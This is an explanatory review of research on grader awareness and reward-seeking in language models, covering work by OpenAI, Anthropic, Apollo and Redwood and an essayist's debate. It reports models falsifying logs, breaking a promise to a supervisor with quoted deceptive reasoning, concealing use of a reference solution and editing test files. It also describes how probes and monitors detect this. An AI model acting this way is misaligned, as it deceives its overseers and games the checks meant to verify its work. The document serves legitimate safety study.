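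OpenAI has changed its definition of verbalised metagaming since March. The OpenAI card for Astra defines it as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of engaging only with the intended task, and no longer mentions a story. OpenAI also added a narrower category, oversight gaming, for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. For the honeypot test, OpenAI instructs its monitor not to count mere knowledge of the evaluation, or of a grader that checks for the answer, as awareness of the trap. The monitor still judges from the text whether the reasoning influenced the action, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is not a causal test.

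### One sentence, several meanings

In the survey test, the late o3 checkpoint wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." This may be an admission that the model wants the grade and is willing to give up other things to get it.

The sentence may also be a guess about the task. In capabilities training, the model worked on many problems where a grader's verdict was the only measure of success. It could therefore take "do the task" to mean "produce the answer that gets marked correct", much as a student in an exam answers the question the examiner probably meant. The student cares about the grade for the purposes of the exam and may care about different things outside it. On this reading, the sentence expresses a mistaken belief about what people want, and a clear correction should change the behaviour.

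Or the words may be mostly habit. Some of the checkpoint's vocabulary had drifted far from normal use. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training, but became more common and more often referred to something outside the story. The checkpoint also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to connect Redwood Research's name loosely with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to other organisations, such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A reader who took the word literally would conclude that the model believed Redwood was testing it. Finding the unusual terms took extensive manual reading, and a monitor that doesn't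 know them could miss some of the metagaming.

The experiments rule out some of these readings in some cases. Habit alone would not explain why the model followed a field called score but not one called cost, or why it talked more about evaluations only when it had a reason to underperform. A simple misunderstanding of the task fits poorly with gaming that continued after explicit prohibitions, although a model that expects tricks can interpret a prohibition as part of the trick. Hobbhahn reports that, in the anti-scheming work, deleting the model's remarks about being evaluated made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such remarks made it less common. The remarks therefore influenced behaviour, but only partly, and they were about being tested, which is different from wanting reward.

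OpenAI also tried to locate the concept inside the model, but the results were inconclusive. It altered the activations of the late checkpoint and the released o3 along a direction meant to separate evaluation from real use. Depending on the test, this improved or worsened the models' behaviour, and in some cases shifting the activations either way removed the misbehaviour. OpenAI concluded that "evaluation or deployment" was probably not the distinction the model was using.

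The late checkpoint's misbehaviour seems unlikely to have come from a villainous persona. Earlier research on emergent misalignment had found that training a model on narrow bad behaviour could give it such a persona in all contexts, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no instance of one when the late checkpoint misbehaved. They also gave it some of the questions that researchers had used to detect broad misalignment in models that learned to reward hack, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning. A checkpoint that falsified logs in 95.2% of attempts did not present itself as malicious, and its chains of thought did not show clearly why it misbehaved.

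## Signs of grader awareness in model activations

A model can take its grader into account without writing about it. To choose each token, the network passes the text so far through many layers of computation, and only the chosen token appears in the output. The Sokoban agents planned their routes internally, without producing any words. Similarly, a language model working on the date function could represent internally that something will score the result, and add a reassuring comment because of it, without mentioning a grader.

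Training gives a model little reason to write such thoughts down. An update strengthens the computation behind a rewarded response whether or not the response explains it. A length penalty discourages the explanation, and so does any grader that reads the reasoning and penalizes it. Developers try to avoid grading the reasoning but don't always succeed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, technical errors caused accidental supervision of the model's reasoning in about 0.1% of training episodes.

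Deliberate concealment is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested how well Claude models follow instructions about their written reasoning, as OpenAI did with Astra, and Opus 4.8 was among the worst. The test is imperfect, but it suggests that Opus 4.8 isn't carefully censoring itself when it leaves graders out of its reasoning.

### Probes, steering vectors and descriptions in words

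We can write a layer's activations at a given token, a list of thousands of numbers, as h. To find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, researchers can compare two prompts that differ mainly in that concept. One prompt might mention only that the assistant is writing code, while the other adds that this is a training episode and that a grader will check whether the code is correct:

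v = h(prompt that mentions grading) − h(prompt that mentions only the code)

The subtraction removes most of what the prompts share, such as the mention of code. The remainder, v, should point towards the idea of graded work, but it also includes any other differences between the prompts.

To use v as a probe, researchers subtract the average activation h̄ from the activation at a given token and measure how closely the result lines up with v:

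score = (h − h̄) · v / (|h − h̄| |v|)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands and v were (3, 4), a token whose activations differed from the average by (6, 8) would score 1, and a token whose activations differed by (4, −3) would score 0. A high score indicates that the concept, or something that tends to accompany it, is present.

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. Researchers add a multiple of v to strengthen the concept or subtract one to weaken it:

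h′ = h − s v

If steering along a direction changes the model's behaviour, something along that direction was affecting it. But any change to the activations can disturb a model, so researchers also steer with directions that should be irrelevant. One of Anthropic's controls contrasts "The train arrived at the station" with "The train left the station". In experiments on Opus 4.8 that suppressed the idea of being tested, control vectors also increased misbehaviour, though less than the real ones did, and steering made the model's output worse in general.

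A probe can only detect a concept that a researcher has thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder does not have this limitation, because it translates activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one underlying model, gives an example from a coding task. The repository's version history contained the reference solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded and justified matching the reference as sensible engineering. The autoencoder's description of the activations at that point was "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The model's final report did not mention the reference.

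Anthropic warns against reading such a description as the model's real thought, because the translator can produce false descriptions. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it reasons about them or acts on them.

### The 5% figure for Claude Opus 4.8

In May 2026 Anthropic used the translator to estimate how often Opus 4.8 thought about graders during training. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across reinforcement learning, picked 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each, and translated the activations at those tokens into words. A Claude model then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or scoring rubric. Anthropic also recorded whether the prompt mentioned grading and whether the model wrote about it.

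In about 5% of the episodes, grader awareness appeared in the activations although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. A second classifier flagged exploitative awareness, where the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended, in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. That sample included episodes where the prompt mentioned grading, so some of these cases may be harmless.

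Anthropic gave no error rates for either classifier, and said it did not trust the method to give precise estimates. A simple calculation shows how much the missing rates matter. If each token independently has a probability p of producing a flag, the chance of at least one flag among 50 tokens is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰:

| Chance of a flag at each token | Chance of at least one flag in an episode |
|---|---|
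| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% |

If a single flag is enough to count an episode, a translator and judge that wrongly flagged one token in a thousand would produce a rate of about 5% with 50 samples per episode, even if the model never thought about graders. The method could also miss real cases. If the model thought about its grader at one token in a thousand, 50 samples would catch this in only about 5% of the episodes where it happened. The true rate could therefore be well above or below 5%. Anthropic thought the figure might be too low, and had some evidence from other early experiments that the awareness was not simply an artifact of the translator.

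The figure is also an average over post-training, so it may not describe the released model.

### Where awareness appeared in training Claude Mythos 5

The June 2026 study of Mythos 5 provides a better check against random errors. It covered coding environments that Anthropic had sorted by the risk that a model would exploit a model-based grader for higher reward. Awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Errors spread evenly across episodes would not produce that pattern.

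Biased errors by the judge might explain the result. After the first pass over 50 tokens per episode, a Claude model judged whether the episode showed awareness and whether it was exploitative. This judge had read a summary of the training environment, which may have made it more likely to see exploitation where the environment seemed to invite it. The probes had no summary, but their scores were also higher in the high-risk environments overall and, within those environments, on the episodes where the translator had found awareness. This makes the result hard to dismiss as an artefact of the judge. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, but could not measure grader awareness with them.

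The model's thoughts about grading therefore matched its circumstances to some extent, but this doesn't show that it had worked out which graders were exploitable. The high-risk environments rewarded the model's conduct, as scored by another model, while the low-risk ones seem to have rewarded mainly the code. The model may simply have learned that another model judges its conduct on a certain kind of prompt.

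Most of the awareness was what Anthropic calls nominal, meaning the model registered that a grader existed but did nothing obvious about it. Almost none of the awareness appeared in the text. Across successive snapshots of the model, nominal and exploitative awareness both rose in the high-risk environments, though nominal awareness rose more clearly. A third measure, from a monitor that checked the written reasoning for references to instructions that were not in the task, also rose, but the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the translator did.

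These increases resemble the growth of written metagaming in o3. However, o3's reasoning about graders grew during training on capability tasks, while Mythos 5's grader awareness grew mainly where a model was judging its behavior. The results also come from a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one in ways that Anthropic says could matter a lot.

### Suppressing the idea of a grader

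The steering experiment tested whether this awareness had any effect. Anthropic built three vectors by comparing "The Assistant is writing code:" with prompts that added one of the following:

- the assistant is in a training environment and will be graded
- the assistant is exploiting its language-model judge
- the assistant is using a style that explicitly exploits a language-model judge

It then suppressed each direction at every layer while the model worked on a random sample of the high-risk environments. The suppression was weak enough to leave output quality almost unchanged, and a vector from the train sentences again served as the control.

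Anthropic counted three habits in the text that users would see. The model often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, pointed out its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. On the date task, a model with the last habit might end its report by saying that it had kept strictly to the requested format. Suppressing grader awareness made all three habits less common.

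It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behaviour, most of all with the most specific of the three vectors. General damage from steering would not obviously produce that order. The most natural interpretation is that training had rewarded a way of presenting work, which the model's representation of a judge helped to produce. Byrnes expects a model trained on approval from language models to try to influence what the judge believes, and these habits look like a mild version of that.

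The changes were mainly in presentation. Anthropic reports little effect on the content of the solutions or the model's approach to them, though it did not measure other effects. It also did not test the reverse, whether strengthening grader awareness makes the model cheat more.

Anthropic therefore has no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit loopholes in general. It argues that such a tendency should have shown up in its alignment tests, unless those tests were unrepresentative or the model recognised them. The second possibility is a substantial exception, because the same card reports that in the main behavioural audit the model was often aware of being evaluated without writing so.

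### From training to real use

If grader awareness shapes how a model presents its work, the model may behave differently where nothing suggests a grader. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff's use of the model, so it seems to depend on features of the training environments. If so, a useful habit that was rewarded in training but relies on grader awareness would weaken in real use, and users could rarely see it.

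In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real requests and replaced parts of the surrounding software with the kind used in deployment. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the original prompts must therefore have encouraged the habits too. The model may have learned them directly as responses to prompts of that kind, much as the overtrained rat presses its lever.

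### Anthropic's models judging Anthropic's models

Anthropic trained the models and made all of these measurements, and other Claude models did much of the judging. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that agreement among evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions, and that Anthropic underestimates how often Opus 4.8 recognises tests. It concludes that Anthropic is more confident in some of its verdicts than its methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

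Its point about shared assumptions applies less to the probes, which do not need a judge. But probes and translated descriptions can disagree. When Anthropic used both to measure Mythos 5's awareness of being tested, both distinguished tests from real use, but their scores were only weakly correlated across transcripts. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for actual sessions, while the translator detected markedly more awareness. Anthropic could not tell whether the methods were measuring different kinds of awareness or were just noisy.

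Anthropic never used the probe scores as a direct training signal, which helps keep the measurements useful, because training on them could have taught the model to evade the probes while keeping the behaviour. Anthropic did sometimes fix training problems that the monitoring had revealed, so the measurements may still have influenced training indirectly.

Comparisons between models are rough. Anthropic says Mythos 5 reasons about graders somewhat more than Opus 4.8, but the detailed studies of the two models used different mixtures of tasks. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, does not mention grader awareness, although the summaries for the two earlier models did, but this omission isn't evidence that the rate fell.

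### Knowing about a score and wanting it

Probes and translated descriptions can show that a model represents a grader, and steering can show that the representation changes its behaviour. None of these methods shows why the model responds to the grader. Suppose that suppressing its representation of a grader stops a model from announcing how carefully it followed instructions on the date task. At least three explanations would fit this result. The model may want the reward and no longer see an opportunity to earn it. It may have learned to write such announcements whenever a task looks like an exam, with no further aim. Or it may want to help the customer and believe that the judge's preferences are the customer's.

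Anthropic's vectors separate graded work from ungraded work, but they don't separate answers that the model expects to score well from answers that it expects to score badly. Reward-seeking requires the second distinction, and a model could know that it will be graded without estimating its grade.

One could look for an internal estimate of reward by recording activations just before the grader runs and training a probe on them to predict the reward. On most tasks, correct answers earn the reward, so a successful probe might only be detecting that the model thinks its code is correct. Correct code fails, however, when a test expects a wrong output, as in one of Nishimura-Gasparian's coding settings. If the probe's prediction rose when the model wrote code that was wrong but would pass, the model would be representing expected reward separately from correctness. Steering along the probe's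 direction could then show whether the estimate affects which solution the model submits.

Even that would not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because a schemer also has to estimate its scores. Anthropic's steering changed how strongly the model represented a grader, but not what the model believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues change that belief with contrastive finetuning.

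## Testing whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of the lever experiments on rats to language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured how much its behaviour shifted to match. They define reward-seeking as the causal sensitivity of behaviour to such beliefs.

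Reward-seeking in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the task, so a model might think about graders when it codes and ignore them in conversation. The term "grader" is also broader here than in most earlier usage, since it can mean a test's scorer or a monitor that watches a released model.

### The grader gap

To change a model's belief, Højmark and colleagues trained it further on synthetic documents, such as memos, articles and meeting transcripts, that a language model had written about a fictional world. Hu's documents about a reward-maximising Claude had described how the AI behaves. A model could simply imitate such a description, so the new documents described only what somebody rewards or prefers. One of them was the script of a code-review video, which claimed that solutions in a certain style pass 96% of the quality checks in OpenAI's training environments.

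The preferences concerned three style choices in Python. A programmer can build a list in a single expression (a list comprehension) or step by step in a loop. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. A program can catch an error and carry on, or stop at once. A competent programmer could choose either option in each case, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

At first the documents described only one party's preference, and the results were ambiguous. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help its user might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer.

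They therefore gave each model documents about two parties with opposite preferences. In the main comparisons, one party was an automated OpenAI grader that scores code during reinforcement learning. The other was the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, or the EU, whose fictional Digital Code Clarity Act served as a control. A second copy of each model received documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, split evenly between the two parties.

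If f is one of the two styles and R is the share of answers that use it, then

grader gap = R(grader rewards f, other party prefers the opposite) − R(grader rewards the opposite, other party prefers f)

Suppose f is double quotation marks and the other party is the users. The rates in this table are invented:

| Imaginary model | Double quotes when the grader rewards them and users prefer single | Double quotes when the grader rewards single and users prefer double | Grader gap |
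|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans towards the users | 45% | 75% | −30 points |
| Follows its own habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the effect of the model's ordinary habits. Højmark and colleagues write in their summary on OpenAI's blog that it also controls for the possibility that the documents merely bring a style to mind, because both copies train on documents about both styles.

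A gap in percentage points has a drawback when a model nearly always or nearly never uses a style, because the rate R has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), for most results. On this scale, a rise from 40% to 70% is a gap of 1.25, and a rise from 90% to 97% is 1.28.

### Why the prompt won't do

Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would be much easier, but Højmark and colleagues expected two problems. A model would probably not believe a prompt saying that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops, and a capable model might recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever it thought the tester wanted to see.

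The results were hard to use. Models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to consider each party. With that instruction, both an early and a late checkpoint of o3 favoured the grader's preferences, but the late one did not do so consistently more strongly. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between grader and leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one, while the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69. When the preferences were in the higher-priority system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. A short label in the prompt that hinted at a hidden purpose changed GPT-5.5's gaps from +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5.

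Højmark and colleagues attribute this to metagaming, which had increased over o3's training. The late checkpoint reasoned at such length about the test's possible purpose that it was hard to trace its final choice to any one thought. It had also become worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goal.

These explanations are reasonable, but part of the case against the prompt method is that it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking the researchers expected. They acknowledge that the signals they took from prompts and transcripts are compatible with either an increase or a decrease. So the trained-in version needs support other than its agreement with their expectation.

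### Coding style over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, from early to late. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. They then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets put a small program inside a situation that invites misconduct, such as sabotaging a shutdown script, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code. They included these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about what is being graded.

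Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party was set against the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the late gap is larger than the early one, for each of the four standard sets and for the average. A value of 0.5 means that an increase and a decrease are equally likely.

| Coding tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
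|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise not to use a tool | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a moral dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase varies a good deal across tasks. It is unclear on the programming exercises with tools, which look most like everyday programming work. On the ten added sets, 20 of the 30 comparisons have a probability above 0.95. Højmark and colleagues do not know why some tasks show less of an increase. Those tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may think of the documents less often while doing them.

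The average gaps moved much less where neither party was the grader, but the gap between users and EU law probably rose too. The probability of a rise was 0.980 for that gap, 0.835 for leadership and EU law, and 0.623 for users and leadership.

These probabilities account only for chance in which answers the models sampled. Each copy comes from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently. Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier recipe. The final rates were close, between 82% and 86%, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the real variation is probably larger. Averaging over the 14 sets does not remove this variation, because the same six copies of each checkpoint (three styles in two directions) produced all the results in any one column of the table.

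### Promises and logs

The same method can test whether a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader. Here, the documents described tasks that an agent could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

The copies then received a coding task that they couldn't complete without a certain editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance could shift it by roughly three to six points. Even the early checkpoint's smaller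 gap is therefore probably real.

After seeing documents saying the grader rewards finishing, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it had before seeing any documents (87%). Documents saying the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A reward-seeker would behave this way if it had already concluded from its training that graders reward finished tasks. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they made promises and honesty more prominent.

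In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would fail an honest refusal and decided to make the promise and break it. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." Højmark and colleagues label their transcripts as cherry-picked, so this one shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

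In Log Falsification, the test about false records, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Both honesty tests compare the grader only with OpenAI's leadership, so they lack the comparison between two other parties that makes the style results more convincing. The gap could also have widened because the late checkpoint had become more responsive to documents about anybody's wishes.

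### Models with a known aim

Nobody knows in advance what an o3 checkpoint is aiming at, so the researchers also trained three models with known aims, starting from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each learned from examples to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. To make the examples, the researchers instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve the chosen party. They then removed the instructions from the examples and had the model's reasoning rewritten so that the preference seemed to be its own.

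On short Python problems, each of the three models favoured the party it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, favoured the grader over the users by 81 points on list comprehensions. On the other three standard sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since this model was the least consistent of the three when asked directly whom it served. It had still moved towards the users on all four sets compared with the original gpt-oss-120b.

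This support is weaker than it looks. The prompt method passed a similar check, in which an instruction told the model whom to please, but the researchers still do not trust that method to rank checkpoints. Detecting a strong, newly installed preference is easier than measuring how a weaker one grows over a long training run.

The better test came from two models that Redwood Research had trained, without any involvement from Højmark and colleagues. Redwood had put gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests until both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The documents did not mention such cheats. These are the average grader gaps on list comprehensions in short Python problems:

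| Model | Before Redwood's training | After Redwood's training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood already had the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly and that the model reasoned more openly about reward, which fits its larger change in behaviour. The documents were all about OpenAI, so Kimi K2.5 may not have connected them with its own grader or developer. On one set of tasks, it hardly ever mentioned the documents in its reasoning, and its gaps there were small or negative.

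The gpt-oss-120b result is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating on tests can make it attend more to what graders reward in general, because learning only to edit test files shouldn't change a model's quotation marks or loops. But Redwood trained these models on tasks that were easy to cheat on, and ordinary outcome-based training is presumably less extreme.

### Other explanations for a wider gap

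The preferences assigned to OpenAI's leadership are the least natural part of the experiment. A grader could easily check code style, but a chief executive is unlikely to tell the whole company that double quotation marks express its values. A model might therefore believe the documents about the grader and discount the rest. That would inflate the gap at any one checkpoint, and it could also produce a trend across checkpoints if more training on graded tasks made the documents about graders seem more plausible. Højmark and colleagues asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the realism of the documents out of 20. The late checkpoint rated the documents about every party slightly lower, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not match how much it absorbed in training.

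A bigger problem is that while coding, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned anyone's preference except the grader's, although they could usually state both parties' preferences when asked directly. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one, in about 11% of the longest chains of thought on the ten added sets of tasks, compared with 1%.

To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opposing party. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the added sets, and none on several, so the comparison relies on a few unusual answers.

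Contrasting the grader's preference with the leadership's was meant to rule out belief transfer by forcing the model to choose. But if the model recalls only the grader's preference, it may not notice that there is a choice. In another published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewards single quotation marks, did not mention that the leadership wants double ones, and used single. This counts as reward-seeking under the definition, because the belief about the grader changed the code. It is much weaker evidence that the model would knowingly side with the grader against its developer. The promise-breaking transcript, where the model recalled both parties, comes closer to showing that.

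Højmark and colleagues suggest a useful experiment in which the grader's preferences conflict with PEP 8, the official Python style guide. A model that merely thinks more about coding standards after much practice should follow PEP 8 at least as readily as the grader. They have not run this experiment, but they point out that the increase also appears on tasks other than routine programming.

The o3 results also come from checkpoints that had not been through safety training, and the researchers did not measure the released o3. Safety training might make a model give more weight to its developer's wishes, but it does not reliably remove the tendency to favour the grader. The released model gpt-oss-120b has had safety training, and it leaned 33 points towards the grader on list comprehensions even before Redwood's training.

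That 33-point lean is hard to interpret. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss-120b may have caused it, or the documents may be accidentally biased towards the grader, for instance because graders have more to do with code than executives do. The original Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points, which suggests that the documents do not bias every model towards the grader. Still, it is safer to compare gaps from the same model at different stages than to interpret the size of a single gap.

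Training on the documents also changed more than the models' beliefs. Before the training, the three models with installed aims chose their own party's option in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards they did so in only 37% to 46%, although each still favoured its own party about three times as often as either of the others. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit test files, but afterwards it did so in only 2% of attempts, no more than the unmodified model. It still passed an impossible test more often than the unmodified model (39% of the time against 16%), mostly by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

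The documents therefore seem to weaken the dispositions that the method is meant to measure. This would normally shrink the gaps, so it could explain why they grew over o3's training only if the documents weakened those dispositions more in the early checkpoint than in the late one. Nobody has checked this, and Højmark and colleagues did not test the models on a broad range of unrelated tasks before and after training on the documents.

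They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable. If they found no gap in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to graders or the recipe had failed. Repeated revision also gave them room to settle on a version that showed what they expected, although they used the same settings for Redwood's models, which they had not trained.

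More capable models may eventually recognise that the information in the documents was planted. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected this, and found one such answer, from a Redwood model. The search could only find doubts that a model wrote down.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the central measurement because OpenAI has not released the o3 checkpoints, but they could reproduce much of the rest, since gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are open models and Apollo Research has published the synthetic documents. Redwood Research plans a paper on its two cheating models. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI and Apollo are continuing their collaboration.

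## Fixed habits, flexible pursuit and tasks that look graded

Most people who work with these models every day don't see them look for a grader in everything they do. One might expect that of a model that writes code differently depending on what it believes a grader rewards. In mid-2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for programming, wrote a long essay about the mismatch between this expectation and what users see.

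nostalgebraist started from METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR's tasks resemble work that a programmer might hand over, so someone who knew only this result would expect Sol to be nearly useless. But he used it almost daily and could not remember seeing it cheat. It avoided changing existing tests, to the point that he often had to push it to delete outdated ones. He did see faults that he thought might come from training. Sol sometimes failed to mention flaws in its work that it had probably noticed, and it spent too much effort on narrow points that were easy to check while neglecting vaguer, more important ones.

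### Reflexes and pursuit

His explanation begins with two things that training can produce. A reward-instilled reflex is a previously rewarded behaviour that the model repeats even when the context shows that it no longer earns reward. In flexible reward-pursuit, the model keeps the same aim but changes its means as new evidence comes in. The overtrained rat and the moderately trained rat differ in much the same way, except that a language model can get its evidence from the text of a single conversation.

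His main example of a reflex is the writing style of Claude Fable 5, with its stock phrases and its remarks about its own honesty. He suspects that language-model judges rewarded these during training. Anthropic's steering experiment arguably supports him, since suppressing the idea of a grader made similar habits rarer. If a user complains, Fable can explain eloquently why the remarks don't work on that person and then make another one.

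As evidence of pursuit, he points to agents that break out of test environments. When one approach fails, such an agent uses the details of the failure to choose the next. If training had taught only a fixed habit, the agent would start every session by typing whatever command had worked in its old environments, even on machines where the command does nothing.

A researcher can distinguish a fixed habit from flexible pursuit of reward by giving the model evidence that a behaviour no longer earns reward and seeing what it does. Suppose a model always ends its report on the date function by saying that it followed the requested format strictly. The researcher tells it that a script will score the function and nobody will read the report. If the statement is a reflex, the model will keep including it, but if the model is pursuing the score, it should drop the statement and put the effort into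 the function.

The evidence has to be about the thing the model might be pursuing, which weakens the Fable example. A user's complaint about a phrase is evidence about that user, but the judge in training may have had a rubric that simply checked for the phrase. A model still trying to satisfy that judge would ignore the complaint. nostalgebraist partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a judge of user satisfaction would notice an unhappy user, but that the actual judges may be checking only whether the model did a certain thing.

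He thinks simple judges produce reflexes because the same trick works on them every time. The model never needs to work out what would impress this particular user, so training doesn't reward it for doing so. Pursuit should develop where the trick that works differs from one task to the next. One reader doubted that a single trick is enough, arguing that judges must also reward the substance of an answer, so a model should be able to earn more reward by attacking its judge as determinedly as some models attack test environments. The reader knew of no reports of such attacks and had no good explanation for their absence.

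Another reader questioned whether the line between reflex and pursuit is sharp. If training becomes a little more varied, reflexes will depend on more features of the situation, and they can use facts that the model has already worked out in its chain of thought for other reasons. A large enough collection of these reflexes would pass the test above whenever the evidence resembled something from training. The test is convincing only if it uses a kind of evidence that the model hasn't seen before.

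### Tasks that look graded

The second part of nostalgebraist's explanation is the hypothesis that models pursue the grade when a task looks graded, and behave more or less ordinarily otherwise. A task looks graded if it gives the model a self-contained problem, an environment and a way of keeping score, with no sign of a person who will reply. A question about how to organise a program that real people use looks much less like a graded task.

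He compares this to school and work. In one history class he noticed that the teacher made the correct options in multiple-choice questions longer, and he used this when he didn't know the answer. He doesn't try to work out his manager's marking scheme, but he would probably go back to exam tactics if he had to take an exam. By the same reasoning, a model's good conduct in ordinary use can be real and still depend on the context.

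He prefers to ask whether a task looks graded rather than whether it looks like an evaluation, because people who write alignment evaluations try to disguise them and can change the disguise. Trainers have no such reason to hide that a task is graded. The task has to make clear to the model what counts as success, so graded tasks probably stay recognisable.

His own evidence is informal. He sometimes sets up a loop in which a model submits a solution, sees its score on a rubric and tries to raise it. The Claude models he used for this developed tunnel vision and found solutions that scored well without being what he wanted. When he removed the score and told the model to read the same rubric as a description of the kind of thing he was after, the results were much closer to what he wanted, though perhaps slightly worse by the rubric.

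This is nearly a controlled comparison, because both versions use the same rubric. But he also changed what he asked for, so the result fits both a model that pursues scores and one that follows the instruction to raise a number. He hadn't studied the effect systematically, and he offers the whole hypothesis as something to test.

He was most surprised that skills seem to carry over to ordinary use more readily than cheating does. Sol is better at software design than its predecessors, although design questions have no answer key and, as he understands it, the main difference is that Sol had more outcome-based training.

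The ordinary behaviour may also come from reinforcement learning. One reader guessed that companies train coding agents on realistic prompts, such as the middle of an actual coding session, with complicated rubrics. A model can't easily guess what the grader wants there, so the best way to score well is to do what a sensible user would want. Such a model could be trying to satisfy a grader all the time while expecting a different grader in each context, much as Byrnes expects. Helpful behaviour in ordinary use would then not show that it had stopped pursuing reward.

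### Schoen's reply

Bronson Schoen, who worked on both the metagaming study and the contrastive-belief experiments, disagreed with nostalgebraist. He said that results across many models increasingly contradict the idea that habits explain what training has done, and he cited the grader gap as a rigorous demonstration that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. He also thought nostalgebraist gave too much weight to personal experience. Schoen believed that most users see models reward hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that nobody had claimed models do it all the time, so he saw no mystery to explain.

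He was also unconvinced by the point about software design. He said the labs seem to routinely have one model grade answers against a rubric written by another, and that large artificial coding tasks probably require good design anyway. If so, Sol may have learned design directly from a grader, and its skill is poor evidence that abilities generalise more widely than misbehaviour.

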